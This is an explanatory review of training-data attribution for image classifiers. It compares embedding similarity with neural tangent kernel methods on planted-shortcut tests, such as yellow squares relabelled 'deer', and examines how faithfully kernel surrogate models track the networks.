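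The experimenters have to check that the network uses the mark, because otherwise ranking the marked images first would be a mistake. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) build this check into their test in *DualView*, an earlier version of the DualXDA paper. They mark some of the images in one class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and train a network. They then discard all test images that belong to that class, mark the others, and keep only those that the network assigns to the class. A method passes on a test image if the training image it ranks first carries the mark. A few of the remaining test images could still be ordinary mistakes. Requiring the network to predict a different class when the mark is absent would exclude them.

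Marked images make up 3% of the training set, so Yolcu and colleagues give 3% as the score for random attributions. This baseline is too low for a method that uses labels. The marked images all belong to one CIFAR-10 class, and each class has a tenth of the training images, so 30% of that class is marked. A method that picked a random training image from the predicted class would pass about 30% of the time without detecting the mark.

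### The yellow-square experiment

In 2023 Engel and colleagues used a planted shortcut to compare embeddings with gradients. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images "deer". The technique comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to control a network's behaviour. They trained a convolutional network with about 820,000 parameters on this data, and prepared a clean test set and a copy with a square on every image. The network classified nearly every marked test image as a deer, so it had learned the shortcut.

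For each test image, they found the five most similar training images under each kernel. If three of the five had squares, they flagged the test image as having one too. Precision is the share of flagged images that had a square, and recall is the share of images with a square that were flagged.

| Kernel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 99.99% | 99.97% |
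| Trace NTK with compressed gradients | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Pseudo-NTK (a cheaper variant) with compressed gradients | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Embedding kernel | 99.71% | 100.00% |
| Final-layer kernel | 1.65% | 50.61% |

The trace NTK and the embedding kernel both caught every marked image. With 10,000 images in each test set, their precision corresponds to about 1 false alarm for the trace NTK and 29 for the embedding kernel. The difference is small and comes from a single network. Engel and colleagues reasonably treat all the kernels except the final-layer kernel as comparable.

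The two figures for the final-layer kernel can't both be right if the experiment worked as described. A recall of 50.61% means the rule flagged 5,061 of the 10,000 marked images. For these to be only 1.65% of all the images it flagged, it would also have needed to flag about 300,000 clean images, but there were only 10,000. Flagging all of those would still have given a precision of about 34%.

Swapping the two figures would remove the contradiction. The rule would then have flagged about 165 marked images and 161 clean ones, so the final-layer kernel would be useless for telling them apart. But the printed recall may be correct. The training set had about 5,000 marked images labelled "deer" and 4,500 to 5,000 ordinary deer. If neural collapse had made their final-layer embeddings indistinguishable, the five neighbours of a marked test image would be a random draw from both groups, and three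 or more would be marked 50% to 55% of the time. However, the rule would also flag about half of the clean deer, so the precision should be about 90%. Collapse also wouldn't explain why a surrogate model built on this kernel failed on the marked images. The final-layer kernel probably did badly, but we can't tell how badly or why from the published figures.

### The missing control

The embedding kernel retrieved pink images for the puppy. Its sensitivity to pixel values looked like a possible fault there, but it helps here because the network does use the yellow square. A program that searched for yellow squares without using the network would score 100% on both measures. The experiment can therefore show that a method misses a shortcut in the model, but not that the explanation itself relies on a shortcut. Testing for that requires a cue that the network ignores.

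The clean test images don't solve this problem. They have no square, so they only show that a kernel doesn't retrieve marked training images for every test image.

A better control would add a second visible cue that is unrelated to the label. For example, experimenters could put a blue square of the same size on a random tenth of the training images in every class, without changing the labels. They would first confirm that adding a blue square to a test image barely changes the network's class scores, then apply the same three-out-of-five rule to the blue squares.

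| | Yellow square, always labelled "deer" | Blue square, unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Method that follows the network's decision | Flags nearly every marked test image | Flags about 1% of marked test images |
| Method that matches visible cues | Flags nearly every marked test image | Flags many marked test images |

The 1% is about what chance would produce. If a tenth of the training images have a blue square and the method ignores it, there is a 0.86% chance that at least three of five neighbours will have the square. Engel and colleagues report results only for the yellow square, where both kinds of method should do well.

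Even in this control, the network might respond slightly to blue squares, so the experimenters would need to report the change in class scores alongside the change in similarity. Blue might also be easier or harder to detect than yellow, which they could check by training a second network with the colours swapped. A small square covers far less of the picture than a pink background, so a method could be unaffected by the square and still match images by their backgrounds. Randomly assigning background colours would more closely test what may have happened with the puppy.

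### Finding the cue inside a training image

A ranking of training images doesn't show which part of each image matters. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine the ranking with a map of the pixels in each training image. To demonstrate the method, they added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 to distinguish sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows.

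In one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the important regions of a test image, mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight a red square because the test image had none. The training images with the most similar loss gradients were sheep with red squares, and the map for the top-ranked image highlighted the square. This is useful because the missing cue would be hard to discover from the test image alone.

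The ranking itself does little to reveal the shortcut. If every sheep in the training set had a square, as the description suggests, any method that retrieved a sheep would also retrieve a square. Loss gradients depend on the label, so they would favour sheep for a test image labelled "sheep" even if the network ignored the square. The evidence that the square matters comes from the pixel map, and Bacha and George show only one example for this task, without accuracy figures.

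The map takes two steps. The first scores each training example by the effect that further training on it would have on the test image. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training example $i$ with respect to the network's parameters, and $g_t$ the same for the test example. If a small update along $g_i$ lowers the training example's loss by $\varepsilon$, the test loss changes by approximately

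$$-\varepsilon\,\frac{g_t \cdot g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

The training example is helpful if the gradients point in similar directions and harmful if they point in opposite ones. Bacha and George use the cosine similarity of the two gradients as the score $S$, partly because it did well in Hanawa and colleagues' tests.

In the second step, they compute the gradient of the score $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels $x_i$. This gradient, $\nabla_{x_i} S$, gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. These gradient maps are noisy, so they average the maps from many copies of the training image, each with random noise added. The map depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the person was most influential for a test image labelled "person", and the dog for one labelled "dog".

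Bacha and George first illustrate the idea with a linear model that has to learn $y = x_1 + x_2$. All the training examples have $x_2 = 0$ except one, $(0, c)$. For a test point $(0, t)$, the whole prediction comes from that example, and within it from the second feature. The calculation is correct, but the example is an easy case for the second step because its first feature is zero and can't contribute.

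These maps can also understate a cue. Suppose a linear classifier uses the toy embeddings from earlier, with a test image (3, 4) and a training image (1, 4), both labelled "dog". The cosine of their loss gradients equals the cosine of their embeddings, 0.92. Removing the pink from the training image lowers it to 0.6, while removing the dog-like shape lowers it only to 0.8, so pink matters more. But the gradient of this cosine is about 0.09 for shape and −0.02 for pink. The training image is already pinker, relative to its shape, than the test image, so a little more pink would make the match slightly worse.

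The map describes the effects of small changes to the image, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a cue altogether. It highlighted the red square on the sheep, so it can find a shortcut despite this weakness. But if a map doesn't highlight a square, that is poor evidence that the square has no effect.

### Does training on the highlighted pixels help?

Bacha and George also tested the maps by masking images and training on what was left. They trained a small convolutional network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and held out the rest. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 most helpful held-out images, which gave 1,000 pairs. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each held-out image, replaced the others with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the masked image for a single step. They then measured the change in the test image's loss, where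 a negative change is an improvement, and compared it with the change after keeping the same number of random pixels.

| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Highest-ranked pixels | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 (−0.147 to −0.059) |
| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 (−0.096 to −0.013) |
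| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The highest-ranked pixels helped more than random ones until the share reached 70%, where the difference was no longer clear. This is decent evidence that the maps contain information about which pixels affect the test image. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because each group of 20 pairs shares a test image, so the pairs within a group are unlikely to be independent.

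The choice of control could also explain part of the difference, because random pixels are scattered across the picture, while the highest-ranked ones may form a recognisable piece of an object. Keeping a random connected region would be a fairer comparison. Masking itself also seems to affect the loss, since keeping a random 10% of pixels reduced it, while keeping 20% or 40% increased it.

Bacha and George describe this check as retraining, but the network takes only one additional step, on an image it had not seen in training. The result therefore concerns what the finished network could learn from the pixels. Testing what it had learned from the original training images would require masking those images and training again from the start.

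A second experiment varied how much the network relied on the shortcut. Bacha and George trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the dogs, using 17 different percentages. As the percentage rose, the networks increasingly mistook ships with squares for dogs, but they could still recognise dogs without squares until nearly all the training dogs had them. For five ships with squares at each percentage, the researchers mapped the ten most harmful training images. The share of the most important pixels that lay inside the square also rose with the percentage of dogs that had squares.

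The rise fits the claim that the maps track the network's reliance on the square, but some of it could come from the number of dogs that have squares. When 5% of the dogs have one, most of the dogs that a method might retrieve have no square to highlight, while at 95% nearly all of them do. The average could therefore rise even if the maps of marked dogs stayed the same. Comparing only training images with squares would avoid this problem. The 0% case does not provide the missing control, because its training set has no squares and the control needs squares that are present but unrelated to the label.

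### A standard score for shortcut detection

The quanda toolkit (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) includes a test with planted shortcuts, adapted from the DualView paper. Its metric also uses test images that trigger the shortcut, and users can filter out images where the network probably didn't rely on it. The metric considers where all the marked training images appear in the ranking instead of checking only the top one.

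The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. One can compute it by going down the ranking, noting the precision at each marked image, and averaging these values. If two of ten training images have the mark and rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of marked images in the training set.

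In their example, Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, after putting a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images. Each class has 500 training images, so the box would be on about 100 of the 100,000 images, and random rankings would score about 0.001. This makes the task harder than the one with yellow squares on CIFAR-10, where one training image in ten had the mark.

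They compared representer points, influence functions, TRAK, random attributions and TracIn, a method that adds up the products of loss gradients from several stages of training. They chart the scores and discuss the comparison's limitations without naming a winner. TRAK works best when it averages over several trained networks, but they gave it only one. To save computing time, they restricted influence functions and TracIn to the final layer's parameters, which they say makes their attributions suboptimal.

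These choices also make the chart a poor guide to whether embeddings or gradients are better at finding shortcuts. Final-layer loss gradients and representer points both depend on the last embedding, so only one of the four real methods, TRAK, used gradients from the whole network. Plain embedding similarity wasn't in the comparison.

The quanda toolkit now makes a fairer comparison possible. According to its documentation, it supports embedding similarity and gradient cosine, and has ready-made shortcut tests for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of animal photographs. It has text versions of several other metrics but no ready-made shortcut test for text. All of the shortcut tests share the limitation of the yellow squares, since a method scores well on them by finding a cue that the network is known to use.

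### Cues that nobody suspects

According to quanda's documentation, the metric assumes a known shortcut. The rule that Engel and colleagues used does too, because counting the marked neighbours requires a list of marked images. Someone examining a real network has no such list. Adebayo and colleagues gave a pessimistic answer for this situation in the title of a 2022 paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*.

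People would probably notice a yellow square anyway, because five pictures of cars, ships and birds, all with yellow squares and all labelled "deer", would make most people suspicious. Natural shortcuts are rarely this easy to see. The compression artefacts in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues were almost invisible, so even if an attribution had correctly returned compressed images, they would have looked like ordinary birds.

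Visible cues pose the opposite problem, because similar images have many things in common. The puppy's neighbours included dogs, pink centres and animals looking at the camera, and a person who doesn't know which cue to look for has to consider them all. Suppose a test image has 100 independent properties, each found in a tenth of the training images, and none affects the ranking. The chance that at least three of the five neighbours have any particular property is only 0.86%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the hundred is about 58%. Three matches out of five are therefore strong evidence if the cue was planted, but may well be a coincidence if someone noticed the cue afterwards.

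More test images would help identify such coincidences. A person who noticed pink backgrounds in one row of neighbours could test the pattern by counting how often pink backgrounds appeared among the neighbours of other dogs on pink backgrounds. This would show whether the similarity score depends on the pink background, and replacing the backgrounds would show whether the class score does too.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes an audit that requires no labelled shortcut regions or predefined concepts. It uses statistical tests on a whole dataset to accept or reject the hypothesis that a network relies on a shortcut, and it locates the image regions involved. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a region contains a shortcut or a legitimate part of the object. Finding the training images that taught the network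 to use these regions would require a separate attribution method.

Experimenters could also use planted shortcuts to measure how well people detect a shortcut when they don't know the cue. They could train some networks with a hidden shortcut and others without one, then ask people who don't know which is which to examine the neighbours and report anything suspicious. The networks without a shortcut would be needed to measure how often an explanation leads people to report a shortcut that the network doesn't use.

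## How does neural tangent kernel attribution work, and is it more faithful?

In the yellow-square experiment, the trace NTK and the embedding kernel retrieved the marked training images almost equally well, which gives little reason to prefer gradients. Better arguments for gradients come from a mathematical analysis of the information they contain and from measurements of how closely a surrogate model built on each kernel follows the network.

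### What the kernel measures

Suppose an optimiser takes one small training step on a single example $x$. It moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss $\ell$, with step size $\eta$. For a network with one output $f$, the output for another input $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\;\ell'(f(x))\;\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The dot product of the two output gradients is the neural tangent kernel. If it equals 20, the step size is 0.01 and the derivative is −0.5, the output for $x'$ rises by 0.1. If the kernel is zero, a small step on $x$ leaves the output for $x'$ where it was.

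A short research note, *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, proposes using this quantity to explain misclassifications. The method would rank the training examples by how much a training step on each would help or harm the prediction, and repeat the ranking at several stages of training. The label enters only through $\ell'$, so the kernel itself does not depend on labels. The loss gradients that Hanawa and colleagues tested do depend on labels, and this probably improved the gradients' results.

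Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK in 2018 to study infinitely wide networks. Under their assumptions, the kernel stays constant throughout training. One assumption, according to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), is that the parameters barely move from their initial values. But the kernels of practical networks change as the networks learn new features. Attribution methods therefore usually use the empirical NTK, which is computed from the trained network's parameters. This is still an approximation. Engel and colleagues cite proofs that a network trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a kernel model, but the kernel in those proofs is the sum of the NTKs from every training step.

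### Making the kernel affordable

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so each image has ten gradients. The full NTK compares every gradient of one image with every gradient of another, which gives 100 numbers per pair of images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 250 billion numbers, or about a terabyte of memory at four bytes each.

The trace NTK compares only gradients of the same class score and adds up the results. Let $g^c(x)$ be the gradient of the score for class $c$ with respect to all the parameters. For $C$ classes, the trace NTK is

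$$\kappa(x, x') = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} g^c(x)\cdot g^c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_{c}\lVert g^c(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{c}\lVert g^c(x')\rVert^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of two vectors, each made by joining an image's ten gradients end to end. It requires only one number per pair of images, which reduces storage from a terabyte to 10 gigabytes.

The gradients are also large, because a ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. Engel and colleagues therefore multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to 10,240 numbers. Each number is a sum of the gradient's entries with random weights, such as +1 or −1. Multiplying matching entries of two images' compressed gradients gives the original dot product on average, and averaging over all 10,240 entries removes most of the noise. For gradients of length 1, an error of about 0.01 remains. In their experiments, the frequency of errors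 fell roughly exponentially with error size.

The pseudo-NTK needs even less compute. It adds up the class scores and takes a single gradient of the total, so the compute it needs hardly depends on the number of classes.

### How gradients can discount a shared background

An embedding similarity compares only a layer's outputs, while a gradient also reflects how the rest of the network uses them. In a dense layer, every unit receives every incoming activation. Let $a$ be the vector of these activations, and let $\delta_k$ be the rate at which the class score changes with the total input to unit $k$. Researchers call $\delta$ the backward signal because training software computes it from the output back towards the input.

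The weight that connects activation $j$ to unit $k$ has the gradient $\delta_k a_j$. Multiplying the gradients of two images and summing over all the weights in the layer gives

$$\sum_{j,k} (\delta_k a_j)(\delta'_k a'_j) = (a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) factorises a layer's part of the neural tangent kernel into the product of two similarities, that of the incoming activations and that of the backward signals. With several classes, the second factor becomes a sum over the classes.

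The values below are illustrative. One training image shares the test image's background, and the other shows the same kind of object.

| | Same background | Same object |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of incoming activations | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Similarity of backward signals | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The activations alone would rank the background match first, but the product ranks the object match first because the class score depends on similar units for the two images of the object.

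The shape-driven and pink-driven toy networks, which have identical embeddings, show the same effect. Suppose each network has one layer of ReLU units before its output, and this layer passes the amounts of shape and pink through unchanged. The test image is again the dog on a pink background, (3, 4).

| | Cosine of embeddings, both networks | NTK cosine, shape-driven | NTK cosine, pink-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
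| Vase on pink, (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Dog on grass, (8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

For the shape-driven network, the first layer adds 24 × 1 = 24 to the kernel between the two dogs. It adds nothing between the test image and the vase, because the vase doesn't activate the shape unit and the output doesn't depend on the pink unit. The dog on grass therefore ranks narrowly above the vase. For the pink-driven network, the vase still ranks first, which is correct.

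The vase keeps a score of 0.57 in the shape-driven network because the output weight for pink also has a gradient, even though the weight itself is zero. Changing that weight would change the dog score in proportion to the amount of pink, so the NTK still counts a feature that the network computes but doesn't use. A shared background also still raises the first factor in the product, so the small dog on pink, (1, 4), would score higher than both images in the table, with a cosine of 0.92.

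### Convolutional layers

Most image classifiers consist mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. The gradient for each weight therefore adds up contributions from the whole image. If $a_p$ is the patch of activations that the layer reads at position $p$, and $\delta_p$ is the backward signal there, the layer's part of the kernel is

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\left(a_p\cdot a'_q\right)\left(\delta_p\cdot\delta'_q\right)$$

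A position that does not affect the class score has a backward signal of zero, so all of its terms are zero. The sum also covers every pair of positions, whereas the embedding kernel compares each position only with the same position in the other image. A dog on the left of one image can therefore match a dog on the right of another.

In the earlier 8 × 8 example, where the object covers 16 of the 64 positions, embedding similarity was 0.8 for the background match and 0.4 for the object match. If the backward signal is the same at all object positions and zero in the background, only the 16 × 16 pairs of object positions contribute. The cosine is then 1 for the object match and 0.2 for the background match.

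The object match can score higher than the background match even when the background retains some signal. If each background position has a tenth of the object's signal, the object match scores 0.94 and the background match 0.34. The two scores are equal when each background position has a third of the object's signal, because the background covers three times as many positions.

Whether real backgrounds stay below that share has to be measured. In the last stage of a ResNet18, average pooling sends the same signal back to every position, and a ReLU unit blocks it only where the unit is inactive. A background that activates the same units as the object would therefore keep its influence. This example also ignores that signals can point in opposite directions and cancel.

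### The final layer's share

The last layer computes each class score as $w_c\cdot f(x)$ plus an offset, where $f(x)$ is now the last embedding. The gradient of this score with respect to $w_c$ is $f(x)$ itself, and its gradient with respect to the other classes' output weights is zero. Adding up the classes gives the last layer's part of the trace NTK before normalisation:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} g^c(x)\cdot g^c(x') = C\,f(x)\cdot f(x') + C + \text{the parts from earlier layers}$$

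The first term is the final-layer kernel (also before normalisation) multiplied by the number of classes, and the second comes from the offsets. The final-layer kernel is therefore one part of the trace NTK, and the earlier layers contribute the rest. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes the corresponding result for very wide networks. Training only the last layer means that a different kernel, the infinite-width counterpart of the final-layer kernel, governs how the outputs change.

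The same decomposition may explain why the pseudo-NTK often retrieved the same images as the final-layer kernel, which surprised Engel and colleagues. Both kernels have the same final-layer part, up to a constant. In the pseudo-NTK, the signal to earlier layers depends on the sum of the output weight vectors $w_c$. The usual cross-entropy loss never changes that sum, because its gradients for the different classes cancel, and a penalty on the weights shrinks it. The earlier layers could then contribute little. The experiments did not test this explanation.

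How much each layer contributes to the kernel also depends on how the weights are scaled across layers, which can change without affecting the predictions. In the shape-driven toy network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves every output the same. But the final layer's part of the kernel becomes 100 times larger and the first layer's part 100 times smaller, so the vase returns to first place with 0.8 against 0.6. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore have different nearest neighbours under the NTK.

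Gradients add information about the decision, but someone still has to choose how to weight the layers, as with the embedding kernel. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) make this choice explicitly in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. In two of their three experiments, before computing gradients for their image classifiers, they rewrite the network in a form that preserves its predictions but scales the gradients according to layer width.

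### How closely do the surrogates follow the network?

In the kernel surrogate model introduced at the beginning, each training image contributes a learned weight times its similarity to the test image, plus an equal share of the offset. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate has 50,000 weights per class, which Engel and colleagues fitted to the same labels used to train the network.

They then compared the surrogate's probability for the correct class with the network's, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of test inputs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.776 means that the two models order about 89% of pairs the same way.

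They also measured the rate of shared errors, which is the fraction of inputs misclassified by either the network or the surrogate that both assigned to the same wrong class. They had fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| Kernel | ResNet18, rank correlation | ResNet18, shared errors | BERT-base, rank correlation | BERT-base, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
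| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Final-layer kernel | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

On rank correlation, the trace NTK comes first for both networks. Its lead over the embedding kernel on ResNet18 is only 0.008, from one trained network and without an error estimate, so it is best to treat them as tied. The lead on BERT-base is large and covers four fine-tuned copies. (Elsewhere in the paper, the trace NTK's correlation on BERT-base appears as 0.78, which would still be well ahead.)

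The kernels rank differently when judged by shared errors. The embedding kernel is slightly ahead on ResNet18, and on BERT-base the final-layer kernel does best while the trace NTK does worse than most. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this measure makes it less clear which kernel is best. They rely mainly on rank correlation and describe the trace NTK as the most consistent choice. Its correlation was at least 0.70 in all eight combinations of network and dataset they tested.

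A surrogate can also reach a fairly high correlation without matching the network closely. Engel and colleagues imagine two unrelated models that are nearly always right about two equally common classes. If the output is the probability of one fixed class, half of all pairs of inputs contain one from each class, and both models order these pairs correctly, so the expected correlation is 0.5. This baseline should be much lower for the probability of the correct class, because an accurate model gives nearly every input a value close to 1. The ResNet18 results are therefore better evidence of agreement than comparing them with 0.5 would suggest.

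### How pink neighbours can add up to a faithful score

The embedding kernel retrieved pink images for the puppy and still produced a surrogate with a correlation of 0.768. This is possible because the surrogate uses all the training images and can give them negative weights.

Suppose a kernel gives 3 points for the same background and 1 point for the same object. The training set has four images, and the surrogate's weights for "dog" are +1 for each dog and −1 for each vase.

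| Training image | Weight for "dog" | Similarity to a dog on pink | Similarity to a dog on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on pink | +1 | 4 | 1 |
| Vase on pink | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Dog on grass | +1 | 1 | 4 |
| Vase on grass | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2 | 2 |

For the dog on pink, the two most similar images both have pink backgrounds, and the vase on pink ranks above the other dog. But the dog score is 2 on either background, because the background points from the dog on pink and the vase on pink cancel out. The surrogate perfectly matches a network that ignores the background.

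The background's contributions cancel only if the training set separates the two cues. Without the image of the vase on pink, the same weights would give the dog 5 points on pink and 2 on grass. Other weights for the remaining three images would still make the background irrelevant, but fitting to the labels alone would not favor them.

The correlation therefore tests the weighted sum, but a person looking at the top five images sees only the similarities. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that their top-five displays are not directly tied to the surrogate's prediction. They suggest building a surrogate that classifies each input by its nearest neighbours. The displayed images would then determine the surrogate's prediction, so its agreement with the network would test how faithful the display is.

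### Correlations with the yellow squares

For the network trained on yellow squares, Engel and colleagues measured the correlation separately on clean test images and on images with a square. They also report the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points.

| Kernel | Correlation, clean | Correlation, squares | Accuracy difference, clean | Accuracy difference, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
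| Trace NTK | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.565 | 0.418 | +0.09 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.554 | 0.665 | +0.07 | −1.3 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.430 | 0.261 | −2.73 | −13.98 |
| Final-layer kernel | 0.552 | 0.454 | −3.50 | −81.25 |

Here the trace NTK has a clear advantage over the embedding kernel on both sets. The embedding kernel's neighbours had been enough to identify every image with a square, but its surrogate matched the network poorly on those images. For the puppy, the neighbours looked questionable but the surrogate did well. Evidently a kernel can find good neighbours without producing a faithful weighted sum, and vice versa.

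Rank correlation may not reflect a large loss of accuracy, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. A surrogate can order the images fairly well but still misclassify nearly all of them because it gives the correct class too little probability. On images with squares, the final-layer kernel's surrogate was 81 points less accurate than the network, but its correlation was still 0.454, higher than the embedding kernel's.

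### The ranking depends on how the surrogate is fitted

A surrogate is supposed to imitate the network, so it would be natural to fit it to the network's outputs instead of the original labels. Engel and colleagues also tried this, and it changed the ranking of the kernels for ResNet18.

| Kernel | Fitted to the labels | Fitted to the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.442 |
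| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.444 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.671 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.768 | 0.472 |
| Final-layer kernel | 0.630 | 0.629 |

The trace NTK fell from first place to last, swapping places with the pseudo-NTK. On BERT-base, every kernel's correlation dropped, but the trace NTK and its projected version stayed ahead at 0.50. Engel and colleagues speculate that fitting to labels works better because the surrogate and the network then solve the same optimisation problem.

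That may be right, but it makes the main result harder to interpret. If a kernel captures how the network compares images, giving the surrogate the network's own answers should help it, or at least do little harm. The correlation of 0.776 depends on both the kernel and the fitting procedure. It is unclear how much of the trace NTK's advantage on ResNet18 would remain with a different procedure, a different optimiser or a second trained network.

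### Cost

The kernels differ enormously in cost. Engel and colleagues report these times on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Network | Full trace NTK | Projected trace NTK | Projected pseudo-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Yellow-square network | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

Most of the computation for the full kernel goes into multiplying gradients with millions of entries for every pair of images. Projection shortens those vectors, which made the ResNet18 calculation about 350 times faster. The researchers consider their layer-by-layer implementation of the full kernel suboptimal, so a better one could narrow the gap in speed.

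For networks with few outputs, they recommend the projected trace NTK. This seems sensible on BERT-base, where projection lowered the rank correlation only from 0.809 to 0.800. On ResNet18, projection lowered it from 0.776 to 0.737, which is below the embedding kernel's 0.768. The embedding kernel also needs only one forward pass per image and no gradients, so rank correlation gives little reason to choose the projected NTK as a surrogate for this classifier.

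The trace NTK also requires more computation as the number of outputs grows, even after projection. Engel and colleagues expect that only the projected pseudo-NTK may be feasible for networks with many outputs. The projected pseudo-NTK took 7.4 minutes on ResNet18, but its surrogate had the lowest correlation there, at 0.407.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Two models can give similar answers for different reasons, so Engel and colleagues describe the connection between the surrogate and the network as an assumption to test for each new pair.

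In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and built support vector machines on the networks' NTKs. The support vector machines agreed with the networks on ordinary test images but were much more vulnerable to tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. The researchers believe the surrogates in their main experiments have the same limitation.

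Shortcuts raise the same problem. If most dogs in the test set stand on grass, a surrogate that relies on the grass and a network that relies on the dog may rank the test images similarly. Replacing the backgrounds and comparing how both models' scores change would test more directly whether they rely on the same feature. The correlations in the tables above come from unedited images, except for those computed on images with yellow squares.

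Work on other kinds of surrogate supports this caution. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogates for networks that predict numerical values could closely match a network's outputs while missing what made the network more accurate than a simpler model. Some surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that heat maps for a smoothed surrogate and for the original network can differ in fine detail even when the usual faithfulness score is high. Neither paper tests training-data attribution with the NTK.

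A short list of images can also be unfaithful even if the surrogate is faithful. If the dog score draws evenly on the 5,000 training dogs, five images supply 0.1% of their total contribution, and five that each counted ten times the average would supply only about 1%. Engel and colleagues believe the normalisation in the trace NTK spreads attribution across many images in this way. Normalisation also raised the trace NTK's rank correlation on both ResNet18 and BERT-base, so the version that better supports a weighted sum may be less suited to a top-five display.

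They ran no study with people, so it is unknown whether a plot of 50,000 small contributions would help anyone understand a network better than five pictures would.

### A planted-pattern test from 2026

Tailor and colleagues tested a different surrogate built on the NTK. It is a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. They score a set of training images $S$ by how much more uncertain the surrogate would be about the test input without them:

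$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{variance without } S}{\text{variance with all the training data}}$$

If removing a set of images doubles the variance, the set's score is about 0.35. The variance depends on the inputs, the kernel and an assumed noise level, but not on the labels. The score therefore measures how much information the images give the surrogate about the test input, not whether they raise or lower the class score.

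To plant a shortcut, the researchers put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each class had its own pattern, and each marked image received the label of the next class. A ResNet-9 learned to follow the patterns almost perfectly. For a marked test image, the correct answers were 50 training images with the same pattern, and the researchers measured how many of these each method placed in its top 50.

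| Method | Share of the 50 found |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process on the NTK, variance score | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process on the NTK, cheaper approximation | 0.974 |
| Cosine similarity of last embeddings | 0.985 |
| Influence function | 0.058 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | 0.010 |
| TRAK | 0.009 |
| Random | 0.011 |

The best NTK method found every marked image. The last embeddings missed fewer than one in 50 on average, which was slightly better than the NTK approximation that needs less compute. So final-layer similarity doesn't always miss planted shortcuts, although the final-layer kernel did poorly in the yellow-square experiment. The two experiments used different networks, patterns and scoring rules, so we can't tell from them why the results differ.

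The other gradient methods did little or no better than chance, apart from a small gain for the influence function. A likely reason is that loss gradients, unlike output gradients, shrink as the network's error shrinks, so images with larger errors outrank marked images that the network fits almost perfectly. Comparisons of embeddings with "gradients" therefore need to specify which gradients are used and how the method scales them.

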